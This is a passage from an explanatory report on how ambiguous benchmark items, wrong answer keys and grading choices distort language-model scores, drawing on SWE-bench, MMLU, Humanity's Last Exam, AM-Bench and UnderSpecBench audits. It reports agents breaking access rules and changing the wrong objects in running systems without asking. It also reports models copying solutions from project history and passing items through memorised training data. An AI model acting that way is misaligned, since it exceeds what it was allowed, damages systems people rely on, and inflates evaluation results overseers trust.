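These runs date from August 2025, and newer models may answer more consistently. One of the five wordings also asks for the viewpoint of an investor "in it" without saying what "it" is, so this wording may not preserve the meaning. Since nobody knows which business would succeed, the experiment shows that the answers changed but not whether they became less accurate.

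The same study tested changes of meaning separately. Changing the question to which business model was better written moved the answers by 12 to 13 points, less than the largest shift from reordering a sentence. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether the meaning changed, so somebody has to read the two wordings and decide.

Estimates of sensitivity to rewording vary widely. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes that keep the meaning can cut performance on popular benchmarks by up to about 21%. Messing's four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, produced scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit then cut off many responses. Messing excluded it because it changed the required format. If those responses had counted as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have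 risen from 2.7% to 70%, and the effect of the missing instruction would have looked like extreme sensitivity to wording.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity has this cause. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave clear instructions. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the clear ones. Their models were small, and on some classification tasks the clear instructions did no better or even worse. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes more of the sensitivity to grading. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Scores varied much less when a language model did the grading. In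 the formula, the wording had changed g but not the model's understanding of the task.

### Why averaging over paraphrases does not remove ambiguity

The usual remedy for sensitivity to rewording is to ask the question in several ways and average the results. Averaging works when each wording biases the answers in a different direction, because the biases partly cancel, but not when every wording contains the same ambiguity.

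Averaging over several wordings does not resolve an ambiguity that they all share. "Count the lines in this file", "How many lines does this file have?" and "Report the file's line count" all leave unclear whether blank lines count. If a model's match rates under these wordings were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average would be 0.5, and a perfect model would still score 90 on the benchmark above. Likewise, none of the wordings in the clothing experiment specifies whether "succeed" means making a profit, surviving or growing. Averaging over them would reduce the effect of sentence order but would not settle which meaning was intended.

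Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different measuring instrument, not another version of the same one. Messing also requires every variant to keep the task constant. A wording that told the model to include blank lines would resolve the ambiguity, but it would also change the item. A researcher following these rules would therefore have to leave it out of the average, and the ambiguity would remain.

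Kishore also shows that standard agreement checks can miss a shared error, using simulated ratings of 120 requests that language learners wrote to a professor. Three simulated models rated every request under four wordings, five times each, and Kishore built in a preference for longer requests. Repeated runs agreed closely, and the combined ratings met the usual standards for agreement with human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked directly whether the models rewarded length more than the human raters did. For an ambiguous item, the comparable check is which reading each answer is based on.

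Paraphrases may still help find ambiguous items. If two wordings suggest different readings, the answers will differ, and a reviewer can look into why. The method fails when a model interprets every wording in the same unintended way.

Averaging over differences that matter can also mislead. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two small models on science questions. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt but led by 16.6 with two. A tester who reported only the average would give Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points, and readers would not learn that Llama-3.2-3B did better without examples. Li and Ni recommend averaging only over differences that aren't specified in the reported result, such as the order of the answer options, and reporting the others separately. By the same reasoning, a tester who knows that an item has two readings should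 report performance under each.

### When scores are too high, and when the error cancels

Under a strict key, ambiguity can only lower a score. If a more lenient grader accepts correct answers under every reasonable reading, and the readings are equally hard, Model A gets its full 90 and there is no bias. But if the unintended reading is easier, the score can be too high. For example, if Model A took the easier reading on half of the ambiguous items and never failed under it, it would score 91, one point above its ability on the intended tasks. Leniency that differs between models distorts a ranking more than leniency applied equally to all of them. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model with a lenient judge can outrank one with a strict judge, and proposes estimating each judge's severity along with the models' abilities.

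Memorization can also push a score above the true ability. A model that has memorized only the intended readings still has to solve the items, so A would score at most 90. If A had memorized the answers to the 20 ambiguous items, it would get all 20 right and score 92.

Many people use benchmarks only to compare models, and some of the error cancels in a comparison. If two models have the same match rate, ambiguity multiplies both scores by the same factor, 1 − q(1 − m), which shrinks the gap between them but cannot change their order. At a match rate of 0.5, A and B would score 81 and 76.5, a gap of 4.5 points instead of 5. That is close enough for most purposes because the models have similar ability. Between models with abilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 36.

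The evidence is mixed on whether models have similar match rates. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, all 15 pairs of the six models shared defaults on the controlled tasks. If models also share default readings, they will tend to fail the same ambiguous items, which lowers every score but changes the ranking less. But *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends partly on the model, because two models given the same question may produce different subsets of its valid answers. When Camuffo and colleagues put their clothing question to six models, one chose the children's business every time and another chose it 15% of the time. The models were judging a business and did not necessarily read the question differently, but the gap is a reason to measure match rates before assuming that they cancel out.

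## How many benchmark items are unclear

How much ambiguity lowers a benchmark's scores depends partly on q, the share of items that are ambiguous. To estimate q, someone has to judge whether each item gives a competent person enough information to reach the answer in the key. Auditors have done this repeatedly for SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, and for several question-answering benchmarks. Their estimates of the share of faulty items vary from a few percent to more than two-thirds, partly because they examined different samples and partly because many of the faults they counted were not ambiguity.

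### Test items made from bug reports

SWE-bench draws on the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. Each item starts from an issue, which is a post reporting a problem, and a pull request, which is the code change a developer submitted to fix it, along with tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs the tests, which the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

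The person who reported the issue was writing to the project's developers, who could reply with questions. The developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Neither was writing a benchmark item, so nobody had to make sure the issue mentioned everything the tests would check.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing anything. A model might reasonably make the setting work. The hidden test instead requires a warning that the setting is unused and deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request.

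To find such items, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 items picked at random. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any of them made the item unfit for use. 38.3% of the items were underspecified, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items for these or other faults and used 500 of the rest to make a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

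The two main percentages add up to 99.4%, but the audit removed only 68.3% of the items, so at least 31% of the items had both faults. This overlap makes sense because when an issue leaves out a requirement that a test enforces, a reviewer can blame either the issue or the test.

Keeping the most severe of the three ratings raises the totals. If three reviewers each wrongly flagged 15% of the sound items, independently of one another, this rule would throw out 39% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter probably removed too many items, since the aim was a clean set rather than an exact error rate. The 38.3% is best understood as the share of items that at least one of the three developers considered seriously underspecified.

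With the best harness tested, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the version without these items. That version has a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original benchmark underestimated the model's ability.

### A function name and two unmentioned bugs

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

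They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of all items, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for features the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

One item with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse, which draws diagrams of code, ignores type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds), and asks for the diagram to show `a : String`. The original developer put part of the fix in a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If a model gives its function another name, or does the work without a separate function, Python cannot load the test file, and the model fails even if its diagrams are exactly what the user asked for.

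One item with wide tests concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It finds numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root 0 when the given number is divisible by p. For example, the fifth roots of 289 modulo 17 should include 0, because 289 is 17 × 17. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the item describes only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

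Both descriptions lack information, though neither is ambiguous in the ordinary sense. A programmer would know what the user wanted in each case but could not find the name `get_annotation` or the two other bugs by rereading the descriptions.

### Passing from memory

Some models pass such items anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involves a change to Django, a web framework, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and its solution used the parameter. Django's release notes mention `edit_only`, and the model had evidently learned about it in training.

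Memory of this kind raises p in the score formula but not a, the model's ability. The model still had to write working code, so its pass is some evidence of its skill. But an equally skilled programmer who had never seen the later version of Django would probably fail, and so would the same model if a company gave it an equally incomplete request about private code. The pass therefore measures both coding ability and knowledge of one project's history. On a 500-item benchmark, 31 passes add 6.2 points, slightly more than the six months of progress that prompted the audit.

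The 31 passes could also mean that the auditors were too pessimistic about what a model can work out from the surrounding code. The reasoning about `edit_only` is good evidence of memory, but it concerns one item. To look for more, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some items. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from just an item's identifying number. This shows that the models had seen those items before, but not how many of the 31 passes depended on memory.

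A model can also look up what a description leaves out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's recorded history. The harness described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page prevents this by deleting the part of the history that follows the original issue and cutting off network access, but a model can still use any solution it remembers.

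### The replacement benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from different projects. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit in which about 30% of the items were judged broken.

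An automated filter first scanned the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious items. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 items and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

Not all of these items are unclear. The audit's four categories are overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, and tests that check too little. A test that checks too little can pass an incomplete solution, which makes scores too high. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

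In one misleading item, the description specifies the exact spacing for printing a table of contents, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the description precisely will fail, and rereading the description wouldn't help.

OpenAI also changed its category names between the two audits, so the faults it had called "wide tests" in February became "underspecified prompts" in July. This shows how hard it is to count unclear descriptions separately from bad tests in these benchmarks. For example, someone could repair the SymPy item by describing all three bugs or by deleting the tests for two of them.

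### What the percentages are percentages of

The 59.4% in the February audit is a share of the 138 items that o3 had trouble with, not of all 500 items in the benchmark. Models fail faulty items more often than sound ones, so a sample of failures contains a larger share of faulty items than the full benchmark does.

An audit of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, shows how large this effect can be. The auditors reviewed the 20 items that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They recommended revising or removing 16 items in the first group but only five in the second. If they had reviewed only the first group, they would have found fault with 80% of the items.

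In the February audit, engineers judged 82 of 138 items (59.4%) faulty. If they were right, at least 82 of the 500 items are faulty, or 16.4%. The audit did not cover the other 362. If one in 20 of those were also faulty, the total would be about 20%.

An earlier estimate put the share of faulty items lower, at 5–10%. It comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Denain found 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to items that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

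| Benchmark and reviewers | Items reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 93 developers | 1,699 chosen at random | 68.3% | About 68%, by a deliberately severe rule |
| SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five systems all failed | 35% | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
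| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 that a filter picked out | 70% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | The same 286 | 87% | 34.1% |

The two audits of SWE-bench Verified probably disagree because the reviewers applied different standards or because the larger team noticed more. The choice of items doesn't easily explain the disagreement. If anything, items that five systems all failed should include more faulty ones than items that a single model failed some of the time. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the margin of error on 14 out of 40 is about 15 points.

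Brand and Denain thought they were being very strict. They rejected one item because its description mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. But the later audit had at least six engineers on each item, which gave them more chances to find real faults and also to raise doubtful ones. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because a faulty item excuses its own model's failure, although the same audit reported that its model had memorized parts of the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and calls 5–10% its previous estimate.

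### Unclear questions and wrong keys

Most of the faults in the coding benchmarks were requirements that the description left out. Question-answering benchmarks also have unclear items, but many of their faults are incorrect answers in the answer key.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reviewed 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They first checked whether the question and its answer options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was right and whether the answer key agreed, so an item with an unclear question and a wrong key counts as unclear. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault of some kind, and the estimate for the whole benchmark is 6.49%.

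The mix of faults varied by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including about 30 with wrong answer keys and about 15 with unclear questions. Many of the virology questions were simple, so the wrong keys may have come from errors in copying from a textbook. The law questions are based on US law but don't specify it, and an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that doesn't appear. In law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the models had memorized the keys.

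In older and easier benchmarks, unclear questions far outnumber wrong answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to make "platinum" versions of 15 benchmarks, clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. Among the 3,062 items in the 14 benchmarks without images, they found 310 poorly written questions and 26 wrong answer keys.

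Some of the 310 items have flaws other than ambiguity. One arithmetic problem mentions ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". Three reading-comprehension benchmarks account for 193 of the 310, largely because their questions are so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. One of their questions asks, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Someone made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in a sensible question, to test whether models notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer. In the other benchmarks, about 5% of the items were poorly written.

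These counts are minimums, because Vendrow and colleagues did not inspect a question if every model's answer matched the answer key. The method would miss an ambiguous question if all the models interpreted it as its author intended.

Wrong answer keys are much more common in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised items were already usable, because they needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

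Among the items that Zhai and colleagues did not accept as they stood, more than 92% of the mathematics questions were well posed, but 36.8% of the answers were wrong. Biology and medicine had nearly the same pattern. Faulty answers were usually incorrect rather than incomplete or vague. In physics, however, only 30% of the questions were clearly valid, and the reviewers could not decide about most of the rest.

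Models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the revision on the items whose question or answer had changed. Part of that gain may come from the method, because models helped propose and check the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer keys may still be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

Physicists later examined some of the same physics questions in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with up to five attempts at each. Reviewers blamed the question or the answer key for 86 of these failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. The 86 are a selected group because they come from questions the model failed, like the items in the February coding audit, but they still make up 43% of the 202 questions.

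For two other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed items whether or not a model had failed them. They found faults in 30 of the 50 items in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 items they reviewed from CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. These figures are better estimates of how common faults are than figures from samples that include only items models failed.

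Ansari and colleagues do not count ambiguity and wrong keys separately, but they give examples of both. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without giving the formula for its energy. Physicists use two conventions for the quantities in that formula, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewer repaired the question by adding the formula. The key to a question about the apparent angles between four stars is wrong because of an arithmetic error in the last step, although the algebra is right.

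A third example is harder to classify. The question asks whether a particle on a damped spring can return to its resting position faster with less than critical damping. The answer key gives "no." The reviewer points out that critical damping gives the fastest return only among those that don't overshoot. So the key is wrong if the question is read literally, but right if the author meant to write "without overshoot" and left it out.

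The audit also shows that grading can lower a score much more than flaws in the questions do. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt was 32.3%. When the physicists worked out their own reference answers for 56 of the 70 challenges and changed the grading, the model scored 82.6% on the original wording. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised the score only to 87.5%.

### How far auditors agree

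Two reviewers of the same item often disagree about whether it is faulty and why. In the physics audit, pairs of reviewers judged whether the item, the grader or the model was at fault, and agreed on 140 of 196 questions (71%). A third reviewer settled the rest. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' categories matched the agents' in 74% of cases. These figures may overstate how often people would agree independently, because the physics reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review, and the engineers could consult the agents' analysis after making their own first judgement.

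Reviewers agreed more in subjects where answers are easy to check. Gema and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa for whether an item had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

When reviewers disagree this often, the total depends on how an audit combines their opinions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in its own benchmark overall, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting an answer as disputed if even one expert dissented raised the figure to 25%. The 2024 audit of SWE-bench used this stricter kind of rule, which is another reason not to compare its 68.3% directly with later figures.

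### When the experts' solutions were wrong

Wrong answer keys are especially hard to catch when few people can solve the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and most other physicists much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 using web search and other tools.

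Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the solutions were corrected, all of these answers proved right.

After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found that two prompts in the set did not fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept the choices that the tested models had made. A later model could still fail by making a different valid choice, so they advise anyone repeating the test to watch for this and for ambiguities the team may have missed.

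The one problem Astra failed, which no other model solved, also depends partly on its wording. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involves what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the prompt". They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise data and bend a few rules.

Many of the other prompts are short and assume a lot of knowledge. One is about a black string, an extended kind of black hole. The solver is meant to find or remember a paper that explains the set-up, then adapt its equations from five dimensions to four. Astra solved it. The wording would baffle most readers, but a specialist would know what it meant, so the item is difficult but not ambiguous.

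The check on the physicists' solutions began with the items where Astra's answer differed from the key. If Astra and the physicist had made the same mistake on an item, it would have counted as a pass, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

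## What models do with unclear instructions when nobody replies

How much an unclear item lowers a score also depends on how the model handles it. The line-counting item, for example, might use a file of 100 lines, 12 of them blank, with an answer key of 100. A model that can't get a reply has roughly five options.

It can pick a reading without mentioning it and answer "88", which counts as wrong here.

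A model asked for a line count can state its assumption that blank lines don't count and answer 88. A program that only compares numbers ignores the explanation and marks the answer wrong if the answer key counts blank lines. A person or a language model acting as judge could see that 88 is right under the stated assumption, but could give credit only if the grading instructions allow it.

The model can cover both readings and answer that the file has 100 lines, 88 of them with text. Some judges would accept this because it includes the right number, while others would reject it because the model didn't commit to one answer. Many benchmarks barely allow this option, since a multiple-choice item takes one letter and a function has to return one value.

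The model can search its surroundings for clues. A script in the same folder may already count lines in a particular way, and if that settles which reading is meant, the model gets full credit. But searching takes time and costs money, and an agent that opens the wrong file may break a rule.

It can also stop and ask. The grader then finds no number and gives no credit.

Under ordinary grading, guessing never scores lower than asking a question, however unlikely the model is to guess the intended reading. Outside a benchmark, asking may be better, because a wrong guess can cause the user more trouble than a short delay.

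### Unclear goals, context and constraints

AM-Bench, the source of the rewritten line-counting task, tests what agents do when instructions are unclear and nobody replies. Huang and colleagues adapted 28 of its 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from another agent benchmark. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs.

Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones. Each underspecified version omits or makes ambiguous either the goal (what the agent should deliver), the context (which files and sources it should use) or the constraints (what it may not do). Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

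An evaluator checked each run for completion and compliance. Completion means the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the rules in the complete version, including any the researchers had removed from its prompt. Success requires both. The researchers also recorded whether the agent explicitly asked for information or permission.

| Version | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) | Runs with a question (%) |
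|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 | 15.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 | 5.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 | 4.9 |

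Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points on average. Most of the unfinished runs broke no rules, and in many of them the agent hadn't stopped to wait for an answer. When GLM-5.3 worked in the Codex harness without a stated goal, 112 of 141 runs ended unfinished without breaking any rules, and the agent had asked a question in only 55 of them.

Some of these prompts give the agent very little information. For example, the goal-missing version of the line-counting task names the input file and lists some restrictions, but contains no request. A competent person would have to ask what to do with the file, so a low completion rate here is weak evidence about an agent's skill.

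Unclear context also lowered completion, by 51.3 points, and it increased token use the most. Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run than with complete instructions. Huang and colleagues think one plausible reason is that agents had to find and compare possible sources. In a subset of 27 tasks, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted an irrelevant source in 75.3% of the context-ambiguous runs, compared with 1.2% of the complete ones. It still finished about half of those runs, so searching sometimes succeeded.

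When constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. A benchmark that checked only the finished work would have missed almost all of this effect.

The meeting-scheduling task shows why that 73-point drop needs careful reading. The complete version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions label them as private and unnecessary. The constraint-missing version omits the ban and those labels, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction breaks the original ban and fails.

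Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording removes the ban on such material and also encourages agents to check it. A careful human assistant would probably fail too, so the 4.7% compliance rate mostly reflects the rewriting and is poor evidence that agents disregard rules. The constraint-ambiguous versions are a fairer test. They still ban clearly secret material, but their tool descriptions present the validation packet as something the agent needs for its final submission. Compliance across these versions was 46.6%.

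### Changes in the rankings

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but their average success rates across the six underspecified versions ranked fourth and fifth.

| | Success with complete instructions (%) | Success with unclear instructions (%) | Unclear runs with a question (%) | Estimated success if questions got replies (%) |
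|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 | 13.6 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82 | 24.8 | 15.9 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69 | 23.7 | 15.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |
| **Harnesses** | | | | |
| Codex | 81 | 22.2 | 10.7 | 29.6 |
| NanoBot | 80 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 |
| NullClaw | 76 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| OpenClaw | 69 | 20.7 | 8.5 | 25.8 |

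The top three models were nearly tied with complete instructions, so small differences could have changed their order. The gap was much larger with unclear instructions, where DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna asked questions less often than any other model, so frequent questions can't explain its low score.

The harness, the software around the model, also affects success, and its effect depends on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate with unclear instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of any combination, at 30.6%. A ranking of models on unclear tasks may therefore change with the harness.

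The repeated runs weaken the expectation that a model will nearly always choose the same reading of an item. With complete instructions, 85.0% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67.0% succeeded every time. With ambiguous goals, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. Of the combinations that succeeded at least once, about four-fifths succeeded every time when the instructions were complete, but only about a quarter did when the goal was ambiguous.

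Agents take many steps and may notice a clue in one run but miss it in the next, so their interpretations of unclear instructions may vary more than those of a model that answers a single question. Some of the inconsistency could also have other causes. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol's output passed the checks, but the run failed because the model had skipped a required step and used a different dashboard.

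### What replies might recover

To estimate how much their agents would have gained from replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let C be 1 if the agent asked at least one question and 0 if it didn't. Let F be the success rate of the same model and harness over three runs of the complete version. The estimated result is:

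estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

If an agent asked a question and failed, but the same combination succeeded in two of its three complete runs, its score rises from 0 to 0.67. If the agent never asked, its score stays the same. A run that asked and succeeded anyway can lose credit, because F may be below 1.

The estimated gain was largest for missing goals, where success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. That would be higher than the success rate for ambiguous goals, which would rise from 25.0% to 31.6%. Agents asked more often when the goal was missing, and a larger share of the runs in which they asked would have succeeded only with complete instructions.

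When constraints were missing, answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate only from 0% to 3.2%. A reply would often have helped when agents asked, but they asked in just 4.9% of runs. Their questions covered 4.2% of the failures that complete information could have fixed, compared with 37.0% when goals were missing. An agent that doesn't know about a rule has no obvious gap to ask about, much like a survey respondent who counts a floor lamp as furniture without hesitating.

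The estimate also moves NullClaw from third place to first among the harnesses, because agents asked questions in 26.6% of its runs, compared with about 9–11% in the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, so a model's tendency to ask can vary by harness.

The estimate is generous in several ways. It assumes that the reply to even a narrow question supplies everything in the complete version, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known this from the start. The replacement also erases any rule violation that came before the question. The estimate could also be too low in one way, because agents that expected a reply might ask more often, and it adds no improvement for runs without a question. Studies in which somebody answers the agent's questions can test these assumptions directly.

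### Shorter briefs for office work

AM-Bench's tasks have strict checks, but much professional work has no single correct output. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such work from 44 occupations. Experts in each field compare a model's product with a professional's without being told which is which.

In one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and the exact format of the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

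The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because some of the decline may come from losing help with the task. A sentence about where to find a figure makes clear which figure the client wants, but it also saves the model a search. Advice on how to approach a problem can make the work easier even if the goal was already clear. GPT-5 is also an old model now and may search less well than its successors.

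Expert comparison is also more forgiving than a strict key. Experts can still prefer a consultant's report that interprets the brief in an unexpected but sensible way, while a line count based on a similarly unexpected reading would not match the key. GPT-5's decline under expert comparison suggests that unclear instructions affect the quality of the work as well as its agreement with a key. The graders rated about 8% of the original prompts underspecified, although every task had passed at least three human reviews.

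### Acting on the wrong target

Some guesses do damage that a benchmark would not record if it only checked whether the task was completed. An agent that deletes the wrong branch of a code repository has destroyed something as well as failed the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark designed to count these cases separately.

It contains 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each has one correct action and 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared one (two levels). Prompts that identify the object least precisely may refer only to something like "the stale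 config" when several objects fit that description.

The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so differences in results don't come from harder tasks. A program compares the system before and after each run and records whether the agent took the intended action, changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. The agents can act without asking for approval.

How clearly the prompt identified the object mattered most. When the prompt named it precisely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, and 9.6% involved a wrong object. When the prompt was vaguest about the object, 8.6% were fully correct and 75.1% involved a wrong object. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the correct share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

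The possible damage hardly affected how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Possible damage is separate from ambiguity, since a prompt can be equally clear about both kinds of system. But a wrong guess does more harm on a shared system, so a careful assistant would ask more readily there.

Across five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong object or did too much in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline range, 55.8–67.8%, includes only runs in which the agent acted. Neither range predicts how often agents cause damage at work, because the instructions are deliberately vague and many companies require a person to approve risky actions. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks may occasionally penalize a reasonable alternative to the one correct action.

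The share of runs in which the model asked a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they didn't test this separately.

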